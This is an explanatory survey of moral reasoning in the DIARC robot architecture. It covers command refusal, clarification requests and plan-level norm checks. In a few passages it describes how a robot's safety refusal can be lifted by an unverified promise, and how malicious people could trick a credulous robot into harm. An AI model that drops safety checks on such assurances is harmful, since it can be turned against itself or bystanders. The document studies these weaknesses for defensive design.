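DIARC still treats the obligation differently from the system of Governatori and colleagues. In their system, the customer has no duty to pay once the exception applies. The DIARC robot keeps the obligation among its beliefs but doesn't derive a goal from it. This is useful because the robot can distinguish a visitor whom it need not obey from a supervisor whom it would obey if the command weren't dangerous. But Governatori and colleagues let a designer state which of two conflicting norms is stronger, whereas in the 2015 DIARC rules any permission to decline defeats any obligation, including one to an administrator.

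### At the edge of the table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rules with a Nao, which is about 58 centimetres tall and has sonar sensors. It stands on a table, near the edge. The person has authority over it, and it has just obeyed the commands to sit and stand. One more rule covers the danger of falling:

```
ahead(noSupport)
  ∧ ¬∃exception(hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self))))
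  ⇒ hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))
```

Moving forward one metre might harm the robot if there is nothing to stand on ahead and the robot has no exception on record. The table tracks the relevant beliefs. Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how the robot processes "I will catch you", so the entry for that sentence is a reconstruction from their rules.

| The person's words | Relevant beliefs afterwards | Goal adopted? | The robot's reply |
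|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk forward" | A wish and an obligation; then, from the sonar, `ahead(noSupport)` and a `failureReason` | Yes, but it fails | "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." |
| "Walk forward", repeated | A wish and an obligation; `ahead(noSupport)`; possible harm; `unsafe`; permission to decline | No | "But, it is unsafe." |
| "I will catch you" | `ahead(noSupport)` and an exception; possible harm, `unsafe` and the permission no longer follow | No command to consider | "Okay." |
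| "Walk forward", after the promise | A wish and an obligation; `ahead(noSupport)` and the exception | Yes | "Okay," and it walks |

When the person first says "Walk forward," the robot adopts the goal because it has no belief about a drop. The Goal Manager starts the walking script, which first switches on the sonar to look for hazards. When the sonar detects no surface ahead, the Goal Manager marks the goal as failed and records both the lack of support and the reason for the failure. The dialogue component then retrieves that reason and puts it into words.

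A sensor check in the walking script kept the robot on the table, and no norm played any part in this refusal. An ordinary program with the same check would also have kept the robot there. Without the check, the robot would have adopted the goal and walked off the edge, because the safety rule depends on `ahead(noSupport)` and nothing else in the demonstration supplies it.

The repeated command has the same wording and meaning, but the robot now believes that the support is missing. From this belief it derives that harm is possible, then that the goal is unsafe, and then that it is permitted to leave the goal undone. The goal never reaches the Goal Manager. To find a reason for the refusal, the dialogue component tests a set of cases that Briggs and Scheutz wrote, and the safety case applies because `unsafe` is provable. This is the only refusal in the dialogue that comes from reasoning about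 norms.

The robot also refuses this time without looking again. If someone had pushed a second table against the first between the two commands, the robot would still have called the walk unsafe, unless some other process, which Briggs and Scheutz don't describe, had removed the outdated belief.

"I will catch you" is a statement, not a command, so the robot's "Okay" only acknowledges it. On the reconstruction, the belief component now holds an exception. The robot still believes that there is no support ahead but can no longer infer that walking might harm it, so it loses its permission to decline. When the person says "Walk forward" again, the robot adopts the goal and steps off the table into the person's hands.

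The published rules don't fully explain that last step. The exception changes what the belief component infers, but the first refusal came from the walking script, and the sonar would presumably still find no support. Either the script also takes the exception into account or something turns off its check. A robot built from the published rules alone might accept the promise and still refuse to walk.

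### A promise that removes a safety rule

Briggs and Scheutz deliberately included the exception in the rule, and a robot needs something like it. The sonar detects the drop, but the person knows whether anyone is there to catch the robot. If nobody could correct the robot, it would be useless to the person beside it, even though it was right about the edge.

In the demonstration, the robot has no reason to believe the promise. The published account does not describe it looking for outstretched arms or considering whether the speaker is strong enough to hold it. In their Scientific American article, Briggs and Scheutz call the robot "credulous" and acknowledge that it could sense a hazard ahead but had no other way of detecting danger. Someone with bad intentions could have tricked it into a damaging fall.

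This weakens the argument from the cliff. A refusal still warns an honest person who has made a mistake, but a malicious person with the authority to command the robot can overcome the refusal with one more sentence.

The exception as printed mentions only the robot moving one metre and the harm this might do to it, not a time, a place or a speaker. If nothing deletes the exception, an assurance given at one table would also apply at the edge of the next, even after the person who gave it had left. The exception lifts only the rule about harm to the robot from a fall. A designer could write a rule about harm to people without an exception clause, and then no assurance would lift it.

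Slavkovik and colleagues would demand more from a person who wants to overrule a refusal. The person would have to show authorisation and accept liability for the consequences. They would allow overruling in an emergency if only the robot is at risk, as at the table edge, but never if bystanders are in danger, because bystanders haven't consented to the risk.

But a person who says "I will catch you" is claiming that the danger has gone, which is not quite the same as overruling the robot's refusal by demanding the action in spite of the danger. The robot needs evidence that the claim is true, and a speaker's willingness to pay for repairs is poor evidence. DIARC's later trust requirement limits whose unverified assurances the robot will believe, though a trusted person can also be wrong about being able to catch it.

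A person can trick the robot without making a false statement. In his article for The Conversation, Scheutz describes a child who pretends to play catch and then ducks, so that the robot's ball flies out of an open window. To detect the trick, the robot would have to reason about the child's intentions. The 2015 rules represent a person's wishes but not their motives.

### The order of checks in 2022

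In 2022 Scheutz and colleagues presented a revised sequence, which they describe as an extension of the earlier work.

| Position | 2015 procedure | 2022 order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this a command for the robot? | Authorization: may this person give it commands, and this one in particular? |
| 2 | Does the robot know how? | Capability: can it do this, here and now, with a good chance of success? |
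| 3 | Do role and norms support the goal? | Obligation and permission: does it have to do this for this person, in this context? |
| 4 | Did the goal fail? | Normative conformity: would doing it, or not doing it, violate a norm? |

The 2022 robot checks the speaker's authority first, whereas the 2015 robot checked it only after establishing that it knew how to carry out the command. The robot stops at the first failed check and gives that as its reason for refusing, so the order determines which reason people hear. If a stranger asked for something the robot had never learned, the 2015 version would say it didn't know how, while the 2022 version would say the stranger lacked authority. The newer answer reveals less about the robot's skills, and Scheutz and colleagues worry about how much a robot reveals to people it has no reason to trust.

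Authority is not absolute in the new scheme. A shopping robot doesn't have to obey a stranger in a supermarket, but if the stranger says that an aisle is blocked and suggests another, the robot should consider the advice. Under the 2015 rules, the robot would not adopt a goal from the wish of someone without a role, however sensible the wish.

In both versions the robot considers its skills before its norms. If an authorised person tells it to do something both wrong and beyond its abilities, it will say that it doesn't know how. That is true, but the person may conclude that the robot would have obeyed if it could. Putting norms first would avoid this impression, but the robot would then have to work out the possible effects of actions it could never perform.

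At the table edge, the order of the checks mattered because the failed attempt added the belief on which the next refusal depended. If every check were a simple test that left the robot's beliefs unchanged, the order would affect only the stated reason and the time taken, since a command would have to pass all the tests anyway. The 2022 robot can avoid some failed attempts by checking an action's steps for missing abilities before it begins.

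The revised sequence also separates obligation from the wider check on norms. In 2015 one rule covered both, and a permission always overrode an obligation. Scheutz and colleagues now write that if acting or failing to act would violate a norm, the robot must weigh the violation against its obligation to carry out the command. Their demonstrations don't show this weighing, because safety is a precondition of every action. An unsafe action can't start, whatever the source of the goal, which makes the precondition stronger than the 2015 permission.

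Slavkovik and colleagues sketch another sequence of checks, which runs from feasibility through safety and norms to efficiency. They doubt that a machine should run them all for every command, since that would slow it down. The checks could instead be triggered by a sign of trouble, such as a low battery or a command that interrupts a task. This saves time only if the trigger is reliable, and at the table edge the command "Walk forward" sounded as harmless as "Stand up".

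### What the authors left undone

Briggs and Scheutz called their mechanisms initial work. They hand-coded the function that finds the reason for a refusal, and they wanted a more general one. With a hand-coded function, a designer who adds a norm to the belief component must also add a matching case for the explanation, or the robot could refuse correctly but be unable to say why.

They planned two evaluations. In the first, they would generate many direct and indirect commands and combine them with situations in which the robot was working normally, was busy or had broken arms. The software would respond in simulated speech, and people online would rate how appropriate, helpful and informative the responses were. In the second, participants would tell a Nao robot in their own words to find and knock down towers of soda cans, and the researchers would study the transcripts and ratings. The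 group had already used the tower task in its protest experiments, but in those a hidden operator controlled the robot and no moral reasoning was running.

The 2022 paper adds filmed dialogues with autonomous robots but not the systematic tests that Briggs and Scheutz had proposed. Scheutz and colleagues call the current methods "very limited" and the general problem "AI-hard", a label for problems that seem to require human-level intelligence. To judge a command properly, a robot would have to foresee long-term effects, risks to people who aren't present, and norm conflicts that arise only once it has begun to act. It would have to do this while someone waits for an answer. Scheutz and colleagues suggest that a robot short of time could either refuse whenever it sees any chance of a norm violation or tell the person that it hasn't been able to check everything.

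## How ambiguous commands are checked before the robot asks a question

The acceptance procedure needs a definite goal. If two notebooks are on the table, "Get the notebook" doesn't specify one, so a DIARC robot first has to find out which notebook the speaker means. Until 2020, the robot asked before any component had checked whether it should do what the person wanted.

### A question that comes too early

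Reference resolution, the step that works out which things a speaker's words refer to, comes after pragmatics and before goal adoption. DIARC searches possible matches between phrases and objects, calculates each match's probability, and drops those below a threshold. It gets its information from "consultants", each of which stores knowledge about one kind of thing. A vision consultant, for example, can list the objects the robot has seen and estimate how likely each is to be red. If only one match remained, the command went on to the Goal Manager, which checked it for forbidden actions and states. If several remained, the robot asked the speaker to choose.

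This order makes sense for ordinary errands, because asking is less trouble than fetching the wrong thing. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams give an example where it goes wrong. A person tells a robot to punch "the student", but there are two students, Alice and Bob. The robot asks which one, the person says Alice, and the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden. The robot would never have punched anyone, but its question suggested that it might, and its refusal to punch Alice leaves open whether it would punch Bob.

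Jackson and Williams explain why people hear the question this way using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information, and only for as much as they need. A robot that is going to refuse either way does not need the answer. So a listener who assumes that the robot is cooperative will conclude that it is willing to punch at least one of the students.

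In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) wrote that they knew of no architecture except DIARC that could both reason morally and ask clarifying questions. Other robots could ask the same unfortunate question, but only in DIARC would the question bypass moral reasoning the robot already had.

### Whether the question changes people's judgments

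Williams's group ran three online experiments on this. *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018) reports the first. Forty-seven people imagined a robot with some basic ethical training, standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. They rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, how permissible the robot would think it was, and how sure they were that it would obey an order to do so. Then they imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right, and answered the same questions again.

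On average, participants' own permissibility rating rose from 2.38 to 3.83, the view they attributed to the robot from 3.13 to 4.62, and their expectation that it would obey from 4.15 to 5.17. They still thought the act more wrong than right on average, but they now thought the robot considered it more right than wrong.

This experiment had no control group, so the ratings might have shifted simply because people answered the same questions twice. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, repeated it with 60 people, 29 of whom read about a harmless command to inspect the computer, followed by the same kind of clarifying question. In 2019 Jackson and Williams replaced the text with films of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. In the first film, viewers learned that a colleague's experiment had been running on one of the computers all night. In the second, a person told Pepper either to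 inspect "the computer" or to knock it over, and Pepper asked which computer the person meant. Twenty-nine people watched each version.

The table gives the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit the hypothesis that the objectionable exchange raised the ratings than they fit the rival hypothesis. By convention, a factor above 100 is decisive.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Robot's supposed view | Participants' own view |
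|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2018 | 47 | Before and after | 1,319 | 1,069 |
| Text with control group, 2018 | 60 | "Destroy" and "inspect" | 9,398 | 107 |
| Film with control group, 2019 | 58 | "Knock over" and "inspect" | 331 | 310 |

In the film experiment, the two groups differed by about one standard deviation on both ratings, which is a large effect.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the robot's question, because the control groups also encountered a different command. Telling a robot to knock over a computer implies that doing so is acceptable, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that this alone might have raised the ratings. The experiments also don't show what participants inferred. Some may have reasonably decided that the computers weren't important after all, or that the robot's maker had a good reason for letting it knock them over. Someone who drew either conclusion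 could still object to destroying valuable property as strongly as before. All the ratings came from a single short session, so they don't show whether the change lasts or affects what people do.

Jackson's doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence* (2022), makes the stronger claim that people treat a talking robot as partly a tool and partly a member of the community, which lets the robot help shape the community's norms. The experiments are compatible with this claim, but they measured judgments about one act in one setting.

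### Testing every reading first

The remedy in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* is to check every possible reading of the command before the robot says anything. The algorithm starts whenever reference resolution returns more than one candidate:

1. It receives the speaker's identity and the set of readings. "Could you please point to the box?" first becomes `want(human, did(self, pointTo(X)))`, where X is a box not yet identified. The algorithm keeps only the action and replaces X with each candidate in turn, which gives `did(self, pointTo(box1))`, `did(self, pointTo(box2))` and so on.
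2. For each reading, the Goal Manager makes a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge and of the state of the world, so that it can try out actions without moving the robot.
3. In this copy it looks for an action, or a sequence of actions, that would achieve the reading. It checks that no action is forbidden, that none has a forbidden state as its effect, and that all the preconditions hold. If an action passes, the Goal Manager assumes that it succeeds.
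4. The algorithm adds the reading to a list of acceptable readings or to a list of rejected ones, and records the reason for each rejection.
5. It counts the acceptable readings and chooses a reply.

| Acceptable readings | What the robot says | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| None | Why it can't carry out each reading | Waits |
| One | That it assumes the speaker meant this one | Starts the action |
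| Two or more | A question that offers only the acceptable readings | Waits for an answer |

The test covers ability as well as norms, so the robot also won't ask about a box it can't reach. But the simulation only models causes and effects, not physics, so it can't predict whether the robot will fall over on the way.

The algorithm takes its input from reference resolution and uses the Goal Manager to run the tests. It outputs another logical expression, such as `cannot(...)` with a reason attached, which the language components, working in roughly the reverse order, turn into speech. If the command is unambiguous, the Goal Manager checks the single reading as before, without the algorithm.

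### Two notebooks, two vases and a mug

Jackson and Williams demonstrated the algorithm on a simulated robot that could see a red notebook, a green notebook, a plastic vase, a fragile vase and a mug. They made destroying anything a forbidden action. They also made `did(self, get(object3))` a forbidden state, where `object3` is the fragile vase. They suggest this could be because the robot might break it.

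Suppose the person says "Get the vase." The words fit both vases equally well. In the copy of the world for the plastic vase, the action violates no norm and its preconditions hold, so that reading is acceptable. In the copy for the fragile vase, getting things is still permitted, but the effect would be the forbidden state, so the algorithm rejects that reading and records the reason. Only one reading is left, so the robot says, "I am assuming you want me to get the plastic vase." It adds that it can't get the fragile one because that would require a forbidden state, and sets off.

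"Get the notebook" could mean the green notebook or the red one, and both readings are acceptable, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the person says "Destroy the notebook," neither reading is acceptable, and the robot says that it can't destroy either notebook because destroying is forbidden. The older software would have asked which one to destroy.

When only one reading is acceptable, the robot acts on it without asking for confirmation. Jackson and Williams chose this because most people make requests in good faith, and a further question would slow them down. The robot has already checked the action, so a malicious speaker gains nothing. It may still choose the wrong object for an honest speaker, for example if they meant a third vase that the robot couldn't see. Jackson and Williams recommend asking for confirmation where such a mistake would have serious consequences.

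Under the printed algorithm, the robot explains less when two or more readings of a command pass the check. If there were two plastic vases and a fragile one, the robot would ask only about the plastic ones, and a person who wanted the fragile vase would have to work out why it wasn't offered.

The demonstration also assumes that the speaker is entitled to give commands. The published steps include checks for forbidden actions, forbidden states and unmet preconditions, but they don't mention the role rules that create obligations. If a visitor without authority said "Get the notebook," the robot might therefore ask which one and only then refuse, so its question would again have wrongly implied that it was willing to obey.

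### The cash-box films

To evaluate the algorithm, Jackson and Williams recruited 81 people online and excluded one who failed an attention check. The other 80 each watched one of two scripted films. In both, a man arrives first at the office, decides that he deserves a bonus for working alone, and tells Pepper to steal the cash box. In one film Pepper asks whether he means the green cash box or the red one. In the other it says that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. The old and new software, respectively, had generated these replies word for word. Jackson and Williams used films instead of a live robot because they thought it would be unethical to make participants ask a robot for something they believed to be immoral.

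People who saw the new reply were less likely to think the robot considered the theft permissible (Bayes factor 12,924). They also found the reply more appropriate (7,691) and the robot more intelligent (798), and they rated the theft itself less permissible (18.7).

The largest of these figures is the least surprising, since Pepper had just told those viewers that stealing was forbidden. The smallest matters most for the claim about moral influence, and it is strong but not decisive evidence. It avoids the main problem with the earlier experiments because both groups heard the same command, so the difference must come from the robot's reply. But participants gave no ratings before the film, and no third film showed a neutral reply, so the question may have weakened the norm or the refusal may have strengthened it.

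The first film also ends at the robot's question. In a real conversation, the man would then choose a box and the robot would refuse. In the 2022 journal version of *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams accept that including these turns might reduce the difference between the groups, though they doubt it would eliminate the difference. They also point out that, with the new reply, the robot refuses two turns sooner.

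Not every question a robot asks about a command is harmful. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot responded to improper requests with either a rebuke or a question about whether the person should be making them. Permissibility ratings were the same for both responses, probably because neither implied that the robot would comply.

### When there are too many readings

When the robot asked for clarification first, it checked only the reading that the speaker chose. Now, for each possible reading, it needs a copy of the world and a search. The number of readings multiplies when a command contains more than one vague phrase. If there are ten things and ten places, "Take the thing to the place" has a hundred readings. Jackson and Williams expect that some commands could have thousands, which might take too long to simulate and would certainly take too long to list aloud.

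They suggest three responses. The robot could say it doesn't understand and ask the person to be more specific. It could check the two or three most likely readings and offer those that pass, along with "or did you mean something else?" Or it could say it doesn't know what "the thing" and "the place" mean.

The first and third options need no simulation, but they could bring back the original flaw. A robot that answers "Destroy the thing" by saying it doesn't know what "the thing" means seems ready to destroy something once it finds out. If an action is forbidden for every object, the robot could avoid giving this impression by checking the action before it considers the candidates. That wouldn't help with the fragile vase, where the norm depends on the object.

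The plausibility of the robot's assumptions also depends on how many readings of a command are acceptable and how many are forbidden. If one reading is acceptable and dozens are forbidden, the speaker is less likely to have meant the acceptable one. Jackson and Williams say that studies with people would have to establish what the robot should do in that case.

The algorithm covers only uncertainty about which thing a phrase refers to. It does not cover cases where "Can you punch Shaun?" could be either a request or a question about the robot's abilities, or where a speech recogniser might confuse "brake" with "break". The same tests would work for these cases if the earlier components passed on several interpretations instead of only the best one, but the robot would then have even more interpretations to check.

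### When the norm set is incomplete

Jackson and Williams' robot would still have asked which notebook to destroy if they hadn't made destroying a forbidden action. Even when the designer has supplied a norm, it can fail to match the words of a command.

The cash-box scene is an easy case because the man says "steal", which is also the name of the forbidden action. A real thief would more likely say "Bring me the cash box." The parser would then produce a predicate about bringing, which the rule against stealing wouldn't match. Forbidding the state in which someone has money that isn't theirs could still catch the theft, if some component recognised that state.

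Some norms apply only in certain places, such as the norm against speaking loudly in a library. Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) connected DIARC to a norm-aware planner and a module that recognises places, so the robot's norms can depend on where it is. Nearly all the changes were in the Goal Manager, so the clarification algorithm needs almost no changes to use the improved checks.

The robot's wording would have to change. Pepper could say "I cannot steal because it is forbidden" instead of going through the cash boxes one by one. But a robot that is allowed to hit baseballs but not people can't truthfully say that hitting is forbidden, so it would have to mention the circumstance that makes this command wrong.

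## How actions are checked before and during execution

After a DIARC robot adopts a goal, the goal waits in a queue until the Goal Manager selects it. The order depends on how urgent the goals are, how useful their results would be, and the robot's overall affective state. The Action Interpreter then searches the robot's stored actions by name (such as "walk forward") or by result (such as holding a cup).

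Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, give a simple example of a stored action, the one that makes a Nao dance:

```
dance(agent)
  before:       arms(down), head(straight)
  throughout:   standing(agent)
  steps:        raise(arms), lower(arms), look(left), look(right),
                look(forward), raise(arms), lower(arms)
  afterwards:   danced(agent)
```

Operating conditions must hold throughout an action, and postconditions must hold afterwards. None of the conditions on dancing is a norm. When a designer does write a norm as a condition, which of the three kinds they choose determines when the robot notices a violation.

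### The order of the checks

The 2019 overview by Scheutz and colleagues gives the order in which the Action Interpreter checks an action. The failure names in the table come from Tufts HRI Lab's *Enum Class ActionStatus*, a page in DIARC's code documentation.

| Check | If it fails | Name in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the action nor its expected result is forbidden | The action doesn't start | `FAIL_FORBIDDEN` |
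| All preconditions hold | The Action Interpreter cancels the action and reports which conditions failed | `FAIL_PRECONDITIONS` |
| The operating conditions hold from start to finish | It cancels the action partway and reports the same | `FAIL_OVERALLCONDITIONS` |
| All postconditions hold | The action counts as failed, although the robot has already performed it | `FAIL_POSTCONDITIONS` |

Because each failure has its own name, the software can distinguish an action the robot must not do from one it can't do. The code also defines separate failures for obligations and norms that the overview doesn't mention. Two further entries, for "satisfying" preconditions and obligations, suggest that newer versions don't always abandon an action when a condition is unmet. For example, a robot that may give medicine only after a supervisor has agreed could ask the supervisor.

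To test a precondition, the Action Interpreter looks for an observer, an action that checks one type of statement, such as whether two things are touching. It waits until the observer succeeds or runs out of time, and uses stored knowledge only if there is no suitable observer. However, the default setting in Tufts HRI Lab's *Package edu.tufts.hrilab.action* seems to let the robot fall back on stored knowledge even after it has looked and found nothing. This is useful when a cup is hidden behind a box, but risky when the robot is checking a norm. A robot that must not hand a hot drink to a sleeping patient might fail to see open eyes, find a stored fact from an hour ago that the patient is awake, and hand over the drink. A designer can prevent this by marking the condition as one that the robot has to observe.

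Observers are actions too, so a check can itself break a norm. A robot that looks into a washroom to find out whether anyone is there invades the privacy of anyone inside. Scheutz's *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* gives a more serious example. A military transport robot carrying wounded people considers going back for a missing soldier, and makes a detour into enemy territory to find out how strong the enemy is. The detour puts the wounded at risk before the robot has decided whether to go back.

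### Scripts

Most useful actions are scripts. In Sarathy and colleagues' kitchen example, when someone asks for something to cut a tomato with, the Goal Manager chooses a script with three steps: find, pick up and bring. The Action Interpreter first checks the script as a whole, then checks each step only when its turn comes. If a step is itself a script, the Action Interpreter breaks it down too.

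The process ends early if a step fails. In the table-edge dialogue, a failed step of the walking script produced the robot's first refusal. But the robot has already carried out the steps before the failure, so if the robot in the kitchen fails at "bring", it is still holding a knife.

Each step also names the agent that will perform it. If that agent is a person, or a robot that doesn't run DIARC, the Action Interpreter monitors the agent and checks the postconditions. For example, a script could have a nurse unlock the medicine cabinet, and the robot would wait to see the cabinet open.

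### What the forbidden lists can express

According to Tufts HRI Lab's *Class ActionConstraints*, designers specify forbidden actions by type name and forbidden states as predicates. They can also limit which agents may act. The software can check a goal, a chosen action or an action's effects against these entries, and returns a justification with the result.

Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* that, before their work, the Goal Manager forbade actions by type, so a forbidden action was forbidden in every context. For example, a robot that wasn't allowed to take pictures in the washroom couldn't take them in the corridor either.

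Forbidden states are more flexible than forbidden actions. DIARC automatically gives every action an effect recording that it was done, so a designer can forbid an action on one particular object by forbidding the state in which it has been done to that object. This is presumably why Jackson and Williams used a forbidden state to protect the fragile vase in their demonstration. Forbidding the action `get` would also have stopped the robot from getting the mug and the notebooks.

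But the check on states covers only results that the robot knows an action to cause directly. Scheutz points out that an innocent-looking effect can imply a violation. If a robot closes a door, the direct effect is a closed door, which no sensible designer would forbid. But if a patient in the room can't turn the handle, the robot has also locked the patient in. To notice this, the robot would have to combine the effect with its other beliefs and work out what follows, for every action it considers. Scheutz called this a particularly difficult problem, though he saw promise in methods that approximate such inferences quickly.

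### When every option breaks a norm

Discarding forbidden actions works only if the robot has a permissible option left. Scheutz illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot that has the rule "in situation S, do A", although A is wrong in S. If the designer adds a filter that blocks A, the robot does nothing, which may also be wrong. The designer then adds inaction to the list of impermissible options and has the robot choose the best of the remaining ones. In some situations no options remain, so the robot again does nothing, even though inaction is impermissible.

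A robot designed to fall back on the option with the highest utility may choose badly, because ordinary utility need not reflect how serious a wrong is. If it finds a badly wounded person, it might call for help and wait instead of carrying the person to hospital, because carrying uses too much energy.

In *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) presented what they called a first attempt at an action execution system that deals with such cases. The system detects some norm violations and, in a moral dilemma, where every action violates a norm, consults an ethical reasoner about what to do. It also records the robot's actions and any resulting states that might have violated norms, so that the robot can justify itself to people who might blame it.

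The 2015 system seems to have had only a limited ability to handle dilemmas. Jackson and colleagues cite it for the Goal Manager's "rudimentary" moral abilities, meaning its two lists of forbidden actions and states. The robot can use the lists to determine that every option is forbidden, but they don't rank the options, so it needs another way to choose. In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017), Scheutz himself wrote that no cognitive architecture yet had even rudimentary moral competence, meaning the ability to judge situations by norms and values and make sound decisions.

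Frasca and colleagues describe a later version of DIARC in which the Goal Manager records a trace as an Action Execution Tree. The tree holds each step's name, arguments and status, a justification for its success or failure, and the observations the robot made to check conditions. The Goal Manager keeps the tree after the goal has ended.

Frasca and colleagues demonstrated this with the dance on an autonomous Nao. They paused the robot partway through, and it named the current, previous and next steps. After the dance it reported that its estimated chance of dancing successfully had risen from 0.9 to about 0.917. The demonstration involved no norms, and the robot had no failure to explain. Frasca and colleagues wrote that the framework could later incorporate reasons for failure.

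### Norms that depend on the place

The place recogniser that Jackson and colleagues added to DIARC uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surfaces all around the robot. The recogniser divides the resulting cloud of points into small blocks, and has learned which blocks, and which of their features, best identify a place. It outputs a label such as "corridor". Jackson and colleagues chose LiDAR over a camera because it works in poor light and because people standing nearby are less likely to block its whole view.

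The Goal Manager passes this label to a planner, along with the goal, the objects the robot knows about, and every action that its components currently offer, with preconditions and effects. If a component shuts down, the Goal Manager removes its actions from the planner's options. People write the norms in advance, and the planner turns each one into a constraint on the whole plan:

```
C ⇒ forbidden(x)    becomes    ∀k: ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ x⟨k⟩)
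C ⇒ obligated(x)    becomes    ∀k: ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ ¬x⟨k⟩)
```

Here C is the context, x is a state or an action, and k is the number of a step. If x is forbidden in C, no step of the plan may have both C and x. If x is obligatory in C, no step may have C without x. The obligation rule suits a lasting requirement, such as wearing a badge in the lab, but it is awkward for a duty such as signing in on arrival, because the robot must have signed in by the first step at which it is in the lab. Jackson and colleagues give no formula for permissions, which rule nothing out. In the 2015 goal-adoption rule, by contrast, a permission could block a goal.

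The planner combines these constraints with the goal and the actions into one large logical formula. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true, and any solution is a plan that obeys the norms at every step.

If there is no solution, the planner returns an unsatisfiable core, a minimal set of requirements that can't all be met together. These may include goals, norms and preconditions, and dropping any one of them would remove that particular conflict. If the core contains a norm and an action, the norm rules out the action. But a goal can fail for two independent reasons, and a core may include only one of them. If a robot lacked a camera and also wasn't allowed to take pictures, the core might include only the missing camera. Someone might then give the robot a camera, even though it still wouldn't be allowed to take pictures.

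### The washroom scenario

Jackson and colleagues tested the system with a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled research robot without arms, in four kinds of place: a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. In each one, a person tells the robot to report the occupants. To report them it must first have taken a picture, and before taking a picture it must have made a noise to get people's attention. There is one norm, against taking pictures in the washroom:

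```
(always (or (not (did-takepicture)) (not (in washroom))))
```

In the other three places, the planner returned the expected plan, which was to make a noise, take a picture and report. In the washroom, it returned a core showing that taking a picture is incompatible with being there.

The robot didn't carry out any of these plans. Jackson and colleagues had recorded the LiDAR data beforehand, to avoid gathering students during the COVID-19 pandemic, and played it back for the test. They left it to future work to convert plans into scripts that DIARC can run and to turn the core into a spoken refusal. The test shows that the place recogniser, Goal Manager and planner can work together on one norm and three actions. It doesn't measure how often the robot would mistake a washroom for a study room, or how long planning would take with hundreds of actions.

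The norm as written also differs slightly from what people would mean by it. `did-takepicture` becomes true when the robot takes a picture, and in planning languages such a fact normally stays true until an action makes it false. Read literally, the norm would therefore stop a robot from taking a picture in the corridor and later entering the washroom in the same plan. But it would allow the robot to photograph the washroom from the corridor through an open door, because it restricts where the robot is, not what is in the picture. Neither problem could arise in the test, where each plan took place in a single room.

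### One step at a time or the whole plan

Jackson and colleagues objected that earlier work on DIARC had detected only violations by the robot's immediate action. The algorithm for ambiguous commands tries out sequences of actions in a copy of the world, but an unambiguous command doesn't trigger it. If a robot followed a ready-made script for the washroom task and checked each step only when it reached it, it would make its noise and startle everyone in the washroom before finding that it wasn't allowed to take the picture. The planner finds the conflict before the robot acts.

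In that case at least one step is forbidden, but a norm can also forbid a result when every step towards it is acceptable. For example, a clinic might keep its strongest medicines in a cabinet with two locks. Any nurse may hold either key, but nobody may hold both. A supervisor, not thinking of the rule, tells the robot to bring Sam both keys.

| What the robot checks | First key | Second key | Outcome |
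|---|---|---|---|
| Each action and its own effect | Allowed | Allowed | Sam has both keys, and the robot has noticed nothing |
| Each action's effect together with the robot's current beliefs | Allowed | Rejected | Sam has one key and the robot is holding the other |
| The whole plan | Not delivered | Not delivered | The robot finds the conflict before it moves |

DIARC's own check on forbidden states may be able to do what the middle row describes, since it receives the robot's stored information about the world as well as the action's effects.

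Stopping after one key does no harm. But suppose the robot takes away a patient's old walking frame to bring a new one, then finds that it isn't allowed to enter the storeroom. The patient now has no frame, and the robot would have done better to check the whole plan or not to start.

A planner can also look for another way to reach the goal, which a fixed script can't do. If the Husky had been able to count people by their voices, the planner could have used that action in the washroom without anyone writing a special script.

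However, the planner's guarantee applies only to the world as the Goal Manager has described it. Jackson and colleagues send the robot's location with every request, but they considered it wasteful to send everything else the robot knows, since most of it would be irrelevant. If a request leaves out the fact that Sam already has one key, the planner will treat a plan to bring the other one as acceptable. The robot therefore still needs to run checks during execution, even after it has checked the whole plan.

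### Violations that appear only during execution

A patient may be awake when the robot sets off with a hot drink but asleep when it arrives. If being awake is a precondition of the handover, the robot checks this at the bedside and doesn't begin if the patient is asleep. If being awake is also an operating condition, a monitor runs during the handover and cancels it if the patient falls asleep.

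Cancelling an action doesn't stop it at once. According to Tufts HRI Lab's *Class ActionInterpreter*, the cancel command sets a flag, and the running action has to respond to it. This allows a robot to put down a cup that an abrupt stop might spill, but only if the designer has worked out a safe ending for that action. Stopping can also be dangerous. Scheutz describes a factory delivery robot that stops suddenly because a worker is close by, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it.

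A norm can also begin to apply while the robot is moving. In the 2021 system, the Goal Manager sends the robot's location to the planner only when requesting a plan. If a robot started filming in the corridor and rolled into the washroom, the planner wouldn't account for the change until the next request. A designer could make `in(corridor)` an operating condition of filming, but would then have to maintain the same norm in two places.

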